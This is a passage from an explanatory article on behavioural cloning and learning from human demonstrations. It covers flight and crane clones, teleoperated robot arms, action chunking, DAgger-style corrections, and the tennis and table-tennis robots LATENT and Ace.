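The smooth flying was an example of what researchers called the **clean-up effect**, in which a clone performs better than the person it copies. A pilot's log contains lapses of attention and the corrections that follow. These vary from one flight to the next, so pruning tends to remove them and leave what the pilot usually does.

In *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (2001), Camacho and Brazdil trained clones to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. One of them was the pilot and flew 90 level left turns, each with its own target altitude, bank angle and final heading. They used half of the turns to train the clones. The pilot left a control alone in 36 records for every one in which he changed it, so a clone that never touched the controls would have agreed with him 97% of the time. To avoid producing such a clone,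 Camacho and Brazdil trained one decision tree to decide whether to change a control, using equal numbers of both kinds of record, and another to decide how much to change it.

The clone built with C4.5 flew all 90 turns without crashing. A second version used CART, another tree-building program. The table shows the average distance from the target on the turns not used for training.

| | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Angle of bank (degrees) |
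|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Clone built with C4.5 | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Clone built with CART | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

The C4.5 clone was steadier than the pilot in climb rate and bank but worse at holding altitude, and the CART clone was better on all three. This is good evidence for the clean-up effect, although it comes from one pilot and one manoeuvre.

Pruning can only remove mistakes that vary. If a pilot always starts a turn too late, every recording contains the late turn, so the clone will copy it.

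Comparisons between clones and people also make the clones look better than they were. Šuc and Bratko say that typically well below half of the clones researchers produced this way could do the task at all. Researchers tested many clones and reported the ones that worked, but they could not discard a person's bad performances in the same way.

### What crane operators could explain

A container crane operator moves a trolley along a beam while the load swings from a rope below. Beginners go slowly and wait for the swinging to stop. Experienced operators slow the trolley so that the load swings ahead, then speed up to catch up with it just above the target.

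Urbančič and Bratko recorded volunteers on a simulator modelled on the cranes in the Slovenian port of Koper. They also asked the volunteers for instructions good enough to teach a novice or write a program. Bratko reports that attempts to turn these instructions into programs never succeeded. One operator gave exact values for the force, such as 6,000, but said to apply it "a little before" a reading reached its next minimum. A program needs an exact interval, and much of the skill lies in the timing. Urbančič (2001), in *Learning and understanding human skill*, adds that people's descriptions can also conflict with the recordings of what they did.

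The instructions were more useful to other people. Urbančič describes six volunteers who each practised on the bar display for 200 trials, which took eight to ten hours, without watching one another. They then met to compare strategies and did 50 more trials. Two improved significantly. One of them cut his best time from about 76 seconds to 57 and his average from 137 to 120, and said the whole improvement came from one number he had not known before. Another volunteer, who had not yet found a consistent method, became confused when she tried to mix in other people's advice, and did not improve.

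Six more people learned to control the swing on a physical model of a crane. After a similar discussion, one became 13.5% faster and another 20% faster. A third did not improve, and thought he was too used to his own method.

None of these volunteers kept practising without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra trials. Still, one number could plausibly help a person who already has the rest of the skill, whereas a program written from the instructions has nothing else to draw on.

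People can also write better rules when they deal with one situation at a time. Bain and Sammut describe a system by Shiraz in which a trainer watched an autopilot fly and stepped in when it went wrong. The trainer could either take over the controls and demonstrate or add a rule. To add a rule, the trainer compared the present instrument readings with those from the case behind the current rule and picked out the differences that mattered. Shiraz's volunteers could write rules this way for most of the flight, but some found it easier to demonstrate the hardest parts, especially the landing. All of the volunteers, including people who had never used a flight simulator, produced working autopilots by combining the two methods.

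These volunteers had an easier job than the Ljubljana students, because they knew what they were controlling and most of the flight was slow. They also had a more specific question to answer, which is close to Feigenbaum's advice to work through particular cases. This suggests that part of the students' trouble came from having to write the whole program at once.

Urbančič and Bratko also recommend using both sources. An operator's instructions can help the engineer choose which quantities the clone should use. The clone can then supply the exact numbers, which operators estimate more by feel.

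### Brittle clones and the return to goals

Most of the early clones were brittle. Urbančič and Bratko found that a slightly different starting position could be a serious problem for a crane clone. They attributed this partly to recordings that covered too few situations, but more to the clones' lack of goals.

Arentz worked on the first of these causes in 1994. A log of flying in calm air contains few examples of recovery. Sammut reports that Arentz added random disturbances, such as turbulence, to the simulator during recording, and that the resulting clones coped much better with varied conditions. Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar method three decades later.

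Recordings of the fastest crane operators were the hardest to use. Šuc and Bratko say that slow, cautious operators provided by far the most useful recordings for ordinary cloning. A fast operator accelerates hard, which makes the load swing widely, and then has to cancel the swing with exact timing. The clones had trouble controlling the swing as the trolley approached its target. An engineer who records only the fastest experts may therefore get worse clones.

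Bain and Sammut describe how Stirling dealt with the lack of goals by having the expert rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affects each quantity that matters. A program then works out what to do for every combination of small and large errors, including cases where a control has failed, and compresses the results into rules. The resulting controllers were smoother and more robust than the clones, but people had to specify the goals in much more detail. In the original plan, the left turn was complete when the compass heading was between 140 and 180 degrees. Stirling's version also required a bank of 25 degrees, give or take 2, and set limits on pitch, airspeed and rate of climb.

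Other researchers tried to learn the goals from the recordings. The method of Šuc and Bratko learns two things separately: the path the operator seems to be following, and a model of how the machine responds to the controls. At each moment, the controller chooses the action a that makes

the difference between model(s, a) and the desired next state

as small as possible, where s is the present state. In one crane clone, based on a recording of the fastest operator, the desired speed of the trolley was

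v = 0.902 + 0.090X − 0.0018X² + 0.050φ

where X is the trolley's position, from 0 at the start to 60 at the target, and φ is the angle of the rope. If the rope hangs straight down, the desired speed rises from 0.9 to about 2.0 near X = 25, and falls to roughly zero at the target. The last term controls the swing. When the rope angle increases, the trolley speeds up, and when the angle decreases, the trolley slows down.

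This clone finished sooner than the operator had in the recording, though Šuc and Bratko had to correct a second formula, for the length of the rope, by adding 1.3. Without the correction, the rope would have been too short at the target. In a later paper, *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, they report that learning the path and the machine's response separately usually works better than cloning the actions directly.

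The same idea made flight clones less brittle. Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, taught a system both the goal settings and the control skill needed to reach them. The system flew a realistic simulated aircraft in turbulence and could reuse what it had learned on a route with new manoeuvres. Performance improved when the researchers allowed for the pilots' reaction times and their habit of anticipating the next goal.

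In *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut had three pilots fly a circuit through eight square windows drawn in the sky, each 200 feet wide. In some of the recordings, the learning program found that the pilot banked more towards the next window the further it was to one side, and raised or lowered the nose more the further it was above or below. One controller that followed this pattern banked by 1.8 degrees for each degree to the window. Balancing a bicycle follows the same kind of rule, with the rider steering in proportion to the lean.

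The pattern gives only the direction of each relationship, so Šuc and colleagues filled in the numbers at random to make 50 controllers. Of these, 27 succeeded fully or partly. Full success meant flying through all eight windows and landing. For partial success, a controller could miss up to three windows by less than 100 feet each, but still had to land.

Ten clones that had fully succeeded then faced harder tests. All ten completed at least part of the circuit in turbulence, although the pilots had flown in calm air. Eight completed at least part of a changed route with a climbing right turn, which no pilot had demonstrated. This is a clear improvement on clones that failed after a small change in starting position, even though these ten were chosen because they had succeeded on the first test.

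Much of the improvement came from the researchers' choice of what to measure and control. They recorded the angle to the next window and had the rules set bank and pitch instead of stick position. Given that angle, an engineer might have guessed the main rule without recording any pilots. But the log of a more experienced pilot did show that the right pitch also depends on the flaps. Šuc and colleagues admit that a person had to choose which quantities the rules should set, and that the airspeed rule was tied to the original route.

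Later work also used practice to fill the gaps in the recordings. In *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*, Morales and Sammut took useful actions from human flights, then added a phase of exploration and reinforcement learning. Researchers have also continued to describe systems by signs and trends. In *Qualitative Control Learning Can Be Much Faster than Reinforcement Learning*, Soberl and Bratko (2025) report that this approach needs at least a hundred times less experience on the cart and pole than the usual forms of reinforcement learning.

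### Complete recordings and slow clocks

These experiments were a favourable test of cloning, because a simulator can record nearly everything its user sees. Camacho and Brazdil turned off the view of the landscape so that the pilot could use only what the instruments measured. The pilots in *Learning to Fly* used a landmark and marks on the ground to time their turns, but the log contained the aircraft's position, which a clone could use instead. The main inputs missing from the logs were the operators' memories and intentions. Real machines add inputs that these simulators lacked, such as wind on a crane and the force that pushes a pilot into the seat.

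The tasks were not especially fast either. Zalar's log has about 50 records per simulated second, so his pushes of five to eight steps lasted 0.10 to 0.16 seconds of simulated time. If he recorded them at the students' original slow speed, each push took him about a second in real time. Crane runs lasted a minute or more. So the experiments are better evidence about skills that people can't describe than about skills that leave no time to think.

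Most of the operators were students or volunteers with a few hours of practice, and few were experts. Zalar is the only person in these studies known to have tried both to write a program for his skill and to clone it. His case shows that a program can get a working controller from the recordings of someone who could not write one. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to give a larger group the same display and the same knowledge of the system for both tasks, and count every controller that failed.

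## Robot arms taught by teleoperation and correction

People now often teach a robot arm by driving it by remote control, called teleoperation. The operator watches the arm and moves a joystick or similar device while a computer records the camera images, the arm's position and the operator's commands, typically 10 to 20 times a second. The arm can carry out every recorded command, so a model trained on the recordings doesn't have to translate human movements into robot movements. But operators feel less, move less freely and work more slowly than they would with their own hands.

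The loss of touch matters for jobs such as pulling a key off a keyboard. In *Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), operators did this with a robot arm and a small plastic tool. They had to direct the force carefully, because a hard pull can send the key flying. They steered with a SpaceMouse, a knob they could push and twist but which did not push back, so they had to judge the force by eye. The clones trained on their recordings received images and positions but no force readings.

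Teleoperation therefore reduces the problem of hidden inputs. A log of someone pulling the key off by hand would lack the resistance that the person felt. The teleoperated log lacks it too, but this does less harm because the operator never felt it either. An operator standing beside the robot may still see or hear things that its cameras miss. However, the operator may also be less of an expert when working through the robot. A rower who drove a robot's oar with a SpaceMouse could not respond to pressure on the palm, so the log would not need to record it, but the rowing would probably be poor.

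Some controls also restrict how the arm can move. In an experiment in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the joystick moved the arm along only one axis at a time, and the operator had to switch modes to change axis, so a diagonal reach became a series of separate straight movements.

Teleoperators are also slow, especially at difficult moments such as a grasp or release. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on recordings of teleoperated arms and of people moving a gripper by hand. The model estimates that a person with the handheld gripper would typically have followed a teleoperator's path 1.28 times as fast in open space and 1.57 times as fast next to a grasp or release. Much of the teleoperators' extra time is therefore spent hesitating around the object.

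### Which observation predicts the action

Nearly every large robot policy now acts in chunks, outputting several actions at a time. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanations for why this helps. In the process, they measured how far back in a recording one has to look to predict what a person does next.

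The researchers worked mainly with 90 of the 130 simulated tasks in a benchmark called Libero, such as opening a drawer, with 50 human demonstrations of each. They trained networks on half of the demonstrations to predict the next 20 actions from one observation, and checked the predictions against the other half. The simulator recorded 20 steps a second, and the best predictions of an action came from the observation ten steps, or 500 milliseconds, earlier. Any delay up to 17 steps, or 850 milliseconds, gave better predictions than no delay.

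The same kind of network can control a robot in several ways. It can carry out the first predicted action and then take a new observation, or carry out ten actions in a row. It can also make a new prediction at every step but carry out the action it predicted for that moment a fixed number of steps earlier. Such a delayed policy uses a separate observation for each action, unlike a policy that acts in chunks, but each observation is that many steps old.

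| Success rate | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Moving a can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Fitting a square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the 90 tasks, a fixed delay of five steps (250 milliseconds) did better than chunks. That is half the delay that best predicted people's actions. On a separate set of ten longer tasks, the success rate was 78% with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 87% with 250 and 64% with 750.

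### Human delay and machine delay

Part of the half-second comes from the operators. To open the drawer, they moved the arm down to the handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current observation does not show whether the pause has just begun or is about to end. A clone trained only on current observations learns to either wait or pull with some probability, and may pull before the gripper has a proper hold. Adding an observation from before the pause removes the ambiguity, because it shows how long ago the arm arrived.

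A clone's own mistakes cannot explain the half-second, since the prediction test used only recordings of people. The half-second combines pauses, reaction time and people's tendency to continue a movement once they start it. Lazzati and colleagues do not separate these, so it does not measure reaction time alone. People reaching with their own hands begin to correct much sooner.

Human delay is not the only cause of the higher success rates. If it were, chunks would help most on tasks where an older observation predicts people's actions much better than the current one. Lazzati and colleagues found little sign of this. On several tasks the current observation predicted the person's actions almost as well as an older one, yet the clone that acted one step at a time still failed far more often than the one that acted in chunks.

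One reason is that the clone's small errors build up as it moves, so an older observation tends to be closer to what the expert would have seen. In the worst case that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, a one-step clone's error can double at every step, which multiplies it by about a million over 20 steps. With a delay of k steps, the error grows by a factor of at most about (k + 1)^(H/k) over H steps, or roughly 1,300 over 20 steps with a delay of five. Chunks of five have the same limit. This holds only if the physics is smooth and the clone can predict the expert's later actions accurately from an old observation.

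The arm also has its own delay. In a recording that Lazzati and colleagues examined, the arm took about four steps, or 200 milliseconds, to reach the position the operator had commanded, because its motor controller needs time to catch up. This lag would exist even if the operator reacted instantly.

A fixed delay was not enough for the other three tasks in the table, or for a real arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. In 50 trials per method on each task, the delayed policy did better than the one-step clone but generally not as well as chunks. Choosing a delay at random at every step made the policy perform as well as chunks. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunks also help because a policy that acts in chunks uses several different relationships between old observations and present actions, and their errors partly cancel out.

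The results may not carry over to faster control. These experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps a second. At 50 to 60 steps a second, a fixed delay still matched chunks only when the policy handled actions in groups of five. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that people update their visually guided movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so that at higher rates several recorded actions come from one decision.

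### Old observations without the right training

A delay helps only a policy that learned with it. An invented example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose a robot's hand is at rest 10 centimetres to the right of a target, and a clone has learned to remove half of the distance at every step. With current observations, the distance shrinks to 5 centimetres, then 2.5, then 1.25. If the observations are five steps old, the distance x follows

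xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.5xₜ₋₅

The clone keeps correcting for distance that the hand has already covered. The hand reaches the target after two steps, overshoots it by 22.5 centimetres before turning back, and swings wider each time. With this delay, the hand settles on the target only if the clone corrects for less than about 28% of the observed distance at each step. A person working with the same delay would soon learn to correct more gently, and a clone trained on that person's recordings, with the delay included, would learn to do so too.

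Waiting alone does much less harm. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made simulated arms hold still for 250 milliseconds every time the policy computed new actions in *HOMEWARD*, a study of robots whose cameras have moved. Success rates changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points. The objects in these tasks stay where they are, so an arm can pause and resume in nearly the same situation. A robot returning a serve has to keep moving while it computes, so it is closer to the invented example.

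### Moving faster than the demonstrator

A cloned arm normally reproduces the operator's slow pace, even if its motors could go much faster. Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a clone using the joystick that moved one axis at a time, and it took 100 seconds to pick up an object and put it down. The ICLR conference version of their paper, *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, reports that their own method took 11 seconds. They call this ten times faster than cloning, although the two figures give a ratio of about nine.

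Their method takes the goal from the demonstrations and leaves the robot to find its own way there. A network learns to score how close each situation is to the end of the task. In a demonstration that lasts T steps, the situation at step t gets the score

δ^(T − t)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The last situation scores 1, and if δ is 0.9, a situation ten steps earlier scores about 0.35. The robot then practises in simulation by reinforcement learning, and its reward for each step is the increase in the score. The operator's actions play no part in the reward, so the robot loses nothing by moving along several axes at once.

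An earlier version of this idea gave a score near zero to any situation that no demonstrator had visited, which discouraged the robot from taking shortcuts. Li, Jain and colleagues look for stretches of practice that begin and end in situations the network can score confidently, and fill in scores for the situations in between. If the robot leaves a familiar situation 20 steps from the goal and returns to one 10 steps from the goal, the situations along the way get scores between those two. In a simple grid world where the demonstrator could not move diagonally, this was the only method tested that found the diagonal route.

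The robot therefore got the goal and a measure of progress from the operators, and gained its speed through practice. The method needs a task with a clear end point and a way to practise safely.

*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) speeds up a cloned policy without further practice. Playing the policy's actions faster often fails because the arm lags further behind its commands, and the cameras show positions that never occurred in the recordings. Successive chunks of actions may also not match, which makes the arm jerk, and the arm may run out of commands before the policy has computed the next ones.

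Their system, called SAIL, deals with these problems separately. The clone learns to predict the positions the arm reached, which may differ from the ones the operator commanded, and a more precise controller follows those predictions. Each new chunk continues from the previous one unless the arm has strayed too far from its planned path. The arm also slows down for delicate stages, such as closing the gripper. In simulation, SAIL lifted a block four times as fast as the demonstrations without failing, but fitted a square nut only 1.2 times as fast.

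Arachchige and colleagues tested SAIL on real robots against a clone that they had simply sped up. Each method had ten attempts at each task.

| Task | Successes, simple speed-up | Successes, SAIL | SAIL's speed relative to the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 1 | 4 | 1.8 times |
| Folding cloth | 1 | 3 | 2.2 times |
| Serving with two arms | 4 | 7 | 2.4 times |
| Packing chicken | 4 | 9 | 2.3 times |
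| Plating fruit | 6 | 8 | 2.7 times |
| Baking | 9 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| Wiping a board | 9 | 7 | 3.3 times |

The speeds count only successful attempts, and with ten attempts, a difference of one or two successes is weak evidence. SAIL sped up wiping the most, but wiping was also the only task on which it succeeded less often than the simple method. A person wiping a board by hand would feel the contact between the eraser and the board, but Arachchige and colleagues suggest that the precise controller could not adapt to that contact at high speed.

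Another option is to keep the path of every demonstration but change its timing to match quicker demonstrators, as Moon and colleagues did. For cup stacking, they had 412 demonstrations with a handheld gripper and took the pace from the fastest quarter. The resulting policy stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds, compared with 6.02 seconds for a policy trained on the original timing. Each policy succeeded in 29 of 30 trials.

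A policy trained only on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and took 7.14 seconds, longer than the ordinary policy. It had far fewer examples, which may explain much of the failure. Still, the result resembles what Šuc and Bratko found with cranes, where the fastest operators made the least useful recordings. Moon and colleagues also point out that their method can't go faster than someone has demonstrated.

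These results concern how fast a robot moves, not how fast it reacts. The cups and fruit stay still until the robot moves them. An arm that can stack cups in 3.5 seconds could still be too slow to respond when someone knocks one over.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Even a well-timed clone gets into situations that the operator never recorded, and then someone has to show it what to do. The best-known way to collect these corrections is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in the paper that gave the bound for recoverable mistakes. It works as follows:

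1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, sometimes mixing in the expert's actions, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train the clone again and repeat.

If a model trained to copy a cyclist leaned too far, its training data would gain examples of leaning too far, each labeled with what the cyclist would do in that position. After a few rounds, the data would cover the mistakes the model actually makes.

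The third step is difficult for people. In 2013, Ross and colleagues used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees, and the pilot had to supply steering for video the drone had already recorded. Moving the stick did not change the picture, so the pilot could hardly tell whether a push was too strong or too weak. Similarly, drivers who could neither see the road nor feel the car move left out the second turn of a lane change. DAgger relies on the expert's actions rather than explanations, but it can require those actions in conditions where the expert can no longer perform the skill.

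HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives the expert real control. The expert watches the clone, takes over when it goes wrong, drives until the situation is safe and hands control back. While making corrections, the expert can see the effects of each action and respond to them. But the expert must also decide when to step in, and may do so too late.

### Late corrections

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how late corrections affect a robot's performance. They trained a simulated humanoid robot with HG-DAgger, using a computer program as the expert so that they could control how much error built up before the expert took over. With equal-sized sets of corrections, the robot earned an average reward of 4,165 when corrections were prompt, 3,714 when they were moderately late, and 3,343 when they were latest,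 about 20% less than with prompt corrections.

When an expert corrects a robot too late, the robot learns the wrong skill. If a robot car drifts off the road and the expert takes over just before it hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid a tree at the last moment rather than how to stay on the road.

Zhu and colleagues also had people supervise simulated cars, and found that they sometimes took over late without being told to, either because they did not react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover. To make use of these recordings, the researchers asked the person to rate the situation at each takeover from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (already crashed, or past saving). A program used the ratings to identify the earlier actions that were probably to blame, and the car learned to avoid them.

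On a simulated highway, the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road fell from 85% with HG-DAgger to 34%. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout (36% to 24%) and at an intersection (45% to 40%). The highway also had the most data, more than 2,200 takeovers.

The rating is a verbal report, but an easy one to give, because the person only has to say how bad the situation had become, which they could see. They don't have to say how long they took to react or why they stepped in. When Zhu and colleagues used much rougher ratings, 58% of the highway runs ended early, which was still better than HG-DAgger.

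A takeover only helps, however, if the supervisor notices the mistake, decides that the clone will not recover and takes the controls before the damage is done. In a task that lasts half a second, there may not be time for this.

### Disturbing the operator on purpose

According to Li, Zhou and colleagues, takeovers have two further weaknesses. The expert cannot correct the clone until it happens to fail. Once the expert takes control, the robot soon returns to situations that the clone would not have got into, so only the first moments after the switch directly address the clone's mistake.

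Their alternative leaves the operator in control throughout and adds small pushes to the operator's commands. The operator sees the arm go slightly wrong and brings it back, so every demonstration contains recoveries. Arentz did something similar in 1994 when he added turbulence to a flight simulator, but here a second policy chooses the pushes and keeps learning while the operator works.

Li, Zhou and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train this second policy to help finish the task as fast as possible. At first its pushes are almost random. As it improves, its remaining errors should resemble those of a policy trained on the same data, which are the errors the operator needs to show how to correct. By the end, operators who worked with it succeeded more often than those who worked alone.

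The researchers tested the method on a real arm with three operators. They collected data five times for the cable and the key and nine times for the cubes, and gave each resulting clone 20 attempts.

| Average success of the clones | No pushes | Random pushes | Learned pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a cable through a narrow port | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balancing two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
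| Pulling off a key | 63% | 69% | 72% |

The gain on the cable is large, but the gain on the key is small enough to be chance. Nearly all failures with the cubes happen when the arm puts them down or lets go. Operators made most of their corrections at that stage when the pushes were learned, but with random pushes they made many of them after the cubes were in place, when there was little left to learn.

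Each push had to last half a second because the operators found it hard to respond effectively in early trials, when the pushes changed direction more often. The recordings therefore show recoveries from fairly slow disturbances, made at the speed of someone watching an arm and turning a knob. Recording the faster corrections that people make with their own hands would require a different way of demonstrating.

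### Spoken corrections in surgery

A person can also correct a robot in words if there is time to say them. In 2025, a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University described SRT-H, a surgical robot that learned from demonstrations and spoken corrections. One network takes in the camera images and produces an instruction in plain language, which may be the next step of the operation or a small correction, such as moving the left arm further left. A second network turns the instruction and the images into movements. When a person watching the robot told it what to do differently, the correction became training data for the first network.

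The team tested SRT-H on the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery, a sequence of 17 steps. The robot completed every step without human help on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It took longer than a surgeon would. The organs were outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or with tissue that moves as the animal breathes.

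These corrections avoid the worst problems of verbal reports because the speaker says what to do next without explaining how they would do it. But they only work when the task is slow. The tissue stays roughly in place while someone speaks. A short instruction takes a second or more to say, longer than a baseball pitch lasts.

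## Racket-sport robots: what demonstration supplied and what practice supplied

A table tennis ball often spends less than a quarter of a second in flight between shots, according to Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*. That leaves a supervisor no time to take over a robot's controls or call out a correction. Even so, the LATENT system lets a humanoid robot rally at tennis, and a robot arm called Ace has beaten professionals at table tennis. Both systems learned mainly by practising in simulation, but they also used recordings of people, each for different parts of the task.

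### Five hours of strokes and footwork

*Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built LATENT for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. They considered teleoperation infeasible because tennis players sprint at more than 6 metres a second, meet balls travelling at 15 to 30 metres a second, and touch each ball with the racket for only a few milliseconds. Recording real matches would also have been difficult, because the cameras would have had to cover half a court and still pick up small wrist movements.

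The researchers settled for fragments of tennis play, using motion capture to record five hours of forehands, backhands, sideways shuffles and crossover steps by five amateurs. The amateurs moved in an area of 3 by 5 metres, less than a seventeenth of the size of a tennis court. Nobody edited or labelled the recordings.

Such recordings show where a player's limbs went, but not what a robot's motors should do to move the same way. A program therefore cannot clone them directly, and even copying the movements took practice. The training had four steps:

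1. **Fit the movements to the robot.** A program converted the players' poses into poses that the G1 can take.
2. **Copy the fragments.** A network called the tracker practised in simulation, by reinforcement learning, until it could follow the converted movements without falling over. The researchers left out the right wrist, which holds the racket, and disturbed it at random so that the rest of the body would stay steady whatever the wrist did.
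3. **Compress them.** Another network, the decoder, learned to produce the tracker's actions from a short code, a list of numbers that stands for a movement. It learned by DAgger, with the tracker as the expert. This avoids the trouble that human experts have with DAgger, because a program can supply an action for any situation.
4. **Choose and correct.** A planner then practised in simulation, picking a code 50 times a second and controlling the wrist directly. It had to return eight balls in a row, one every two seconds. It earned rewards for reaching the ball, hitting it and landing it near a target, and penalties for missing or falling.

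Left to itself, the planner can combine codes in ways that no person would move, such as switching back and forth between two kinds of step on the way to the ball. The researchers prevented this by keeping each code close to those that are typical for what the robot's body is doing at that moment. If μ is the average code and σ is the usual spread around it, the code sent to the decoder is

z = μ + λσ tanh(a)

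where a is the planner's output and λ is a fixed number. Since tanh(a) always lies between −1 and 1, no part of the code can be more than λ spreads from its average. The planner has more freedom where the recorded movements vary a lot and less where they are all alike.

### What the fragments left out

The recordings contained nothing about how to use the strokes, such as where to run, which stroke to play or when to start it. They also lacked precise wrist movements, because motion capture doesn't track a fast wrist well and converting the motion to a robot's body adds more error. Small errors matter in racket sports. In table tennis, Mukai and colleagues calculate that an error of about 0.17 degrees would move the ball's landing point by 10 centimetres.

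Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed the wrist corrections and the limit on codes in turn to measure how much each contributed. They ran 10,000 simulated trials and counted a trial as a success if the ball landed within 2.5 metres of its target.

| Success rate in simulation | Forehand | Backhand | Front of court | Back of court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATENT | 96.5% | 82.1% | 86.4% | 89.8% |
| Without the limit on codes | 93.1% | 77.0% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
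| Without wrist corrections | 82.4% | 68.9% | 74.2% | 79.1% |

The wrist corrections added 11 to 14 percentage points. The limit on codes added only 2 to 5, but it made the movements much less jerky. Without it, average joint torque during forehands rose by about 70%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning without recordings never learned to return the ball. One of the four other methods that used the recordings also failed to learn this, so having them was not enough. Reinforcement learning might also have got further without recordings if more work had gone into the rewards. But a humanoid can fail in many ways before it hits the ball, such as by falling over, and the recordings let LATENT avoid most of that trial and error.

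LATENT therefore got the components of the skill from five amateurs, and found what Polanyi called the knack of coordinating them by practising.

On a real court, the robot played 20 rallies with a person and returned 10 of 11 forehands (90.9%) and 7 of 9 backhands (77.8%). With so few shots, these percentages are rough. The standard was easier than in simulation, because a ball counted if it landed anywhere in the opponent's court. On average, the returns landed between 3 and 4 metres from their targets.

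Much of this success depended on varying the ball's weight, bounce and air resistance at random during simulated practice, so that the planner could not rely on one exact set of physics. A version trained without this variation returned only 14% to 29% of balls, depending on the stroke and the part of the court. The robot also needed a ball covered in reflective tape and a motion-capture system to track its own position.

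The researchers acknowledge that playing a match takes more than returning balls. In August 2026, a humanoid from Galbot, a company that took part in the LATENT research, played singles against the former champion Zheng Jie. The robot may or may not have been running LATENT. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that it traded forehands and backhands with her until a high, looping ball sent it from side to side and it fell on its back, then got up within seconds.

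### Choosing where to send the ball

Deciding how to use a stroke is a skill that researchers can measure separately from the stroke itself. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to play table tennis strokes that send the ball to a chosen spot. They then froze the strokes and had two simulated robots play each other to train a separate network that chooses among nine landing areas. Because both players used the same strokes, any difference in their results had to come from where they aimed.

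The trained network won 89% of points against a player that always aimed for the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random, and 73% against one that always aimed away from its opponent. Aiming away from the opponent, as a coach might advise, was the best of the three simple rules. The network did better by also considering where it had sent the previous ball, which it could not have learned from a log of separate strokes like LATENT's.

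Rallies also improved the strokes themselves. Dong and colleagues gave one version extra practice against another robot's returns and a second version the same amount of practice against preset balls. The version that practised in rallies was more accurate and made more legal returns. The winning percentages come from simulation, but the real robot has played complete games to 11 points against a recreational player.

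### How Ace learned to rally

Sony's AI laboratory spent about five years developing the robot Ace and described it in *Nature* in April 2026. Its arm has six rotating joints and is mounted on two sliding ones. Nine ordinary cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, and three event cameras, which register only changes in the image, measure its spin. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that Ace learned its striking skills entirely by reinforcement learning in simulation, and that these skills worked on the real arm without further training.

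Ace's policy chooses the next short piece of movement about 31 times a second. It receives recent measurements of the ball's position and spin, the state of the arm, and instructions on where to aim and what spin to use. In training, it was rewarded for getting the racket close to the ball, hitting the ball back, and giving the return the requested speed, spin or placement.

A second network, called a critic, estimated how well each situation would turn out. During practice the critic received the simulator's exact information, while the policy received only imperfect readings like those from real cameras. With the critic's guidance, the policy learned to combine its readings and anticipate the ball's path, which Peter Dürr, the lead engineer, had not thought possible.

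The choice of sensors affects how well the robot plays. Policies that the team trained without spin measurements returned significantly fewer balls when tested on shots recorded in matches, though still more than 65%. They could partly infer the spin from the ball's recent path, much as a clone can use history in place of some hidden inputs.

People did not demonstrate rally strokes to Ace, but human play informed its design. Mukai and colleagues recorded two experienced players to determine how much space the racket had to cover, and based the racket's target speed on published figures for elite players' smashes. They did not copy the human body. The robot's arm is symmetrical and has no separate forehand and backhand, so many details of a human stroke would have no equivalent.

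People also supplied many of the shots Ace practised against. In the 2025 version, 60% of the simulated balls came from statistical models of shots by beginners, coaches and elite players, and the rest were synthetic. In some games, a model trained on elite players' matches helped Ace choose where to aim and what spin to use. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) says the team later added shots from matches with professionals, because Ace had to face stronger play to prepare for it.

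### The matches

In April 2025, Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had trained about 20 hours a week on average. It lost both of its matches against professionals but won one game, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). In December, it won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

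Between February and April 2026, Ace faced eight more professionals and beat seven of them at least once. Mukai and colleagues put the figures at nine and eight, apparently because they count one player's two visits separately. Half of the eight played only in internal tests without outside umpires. Sony AI gives these results for the other four:

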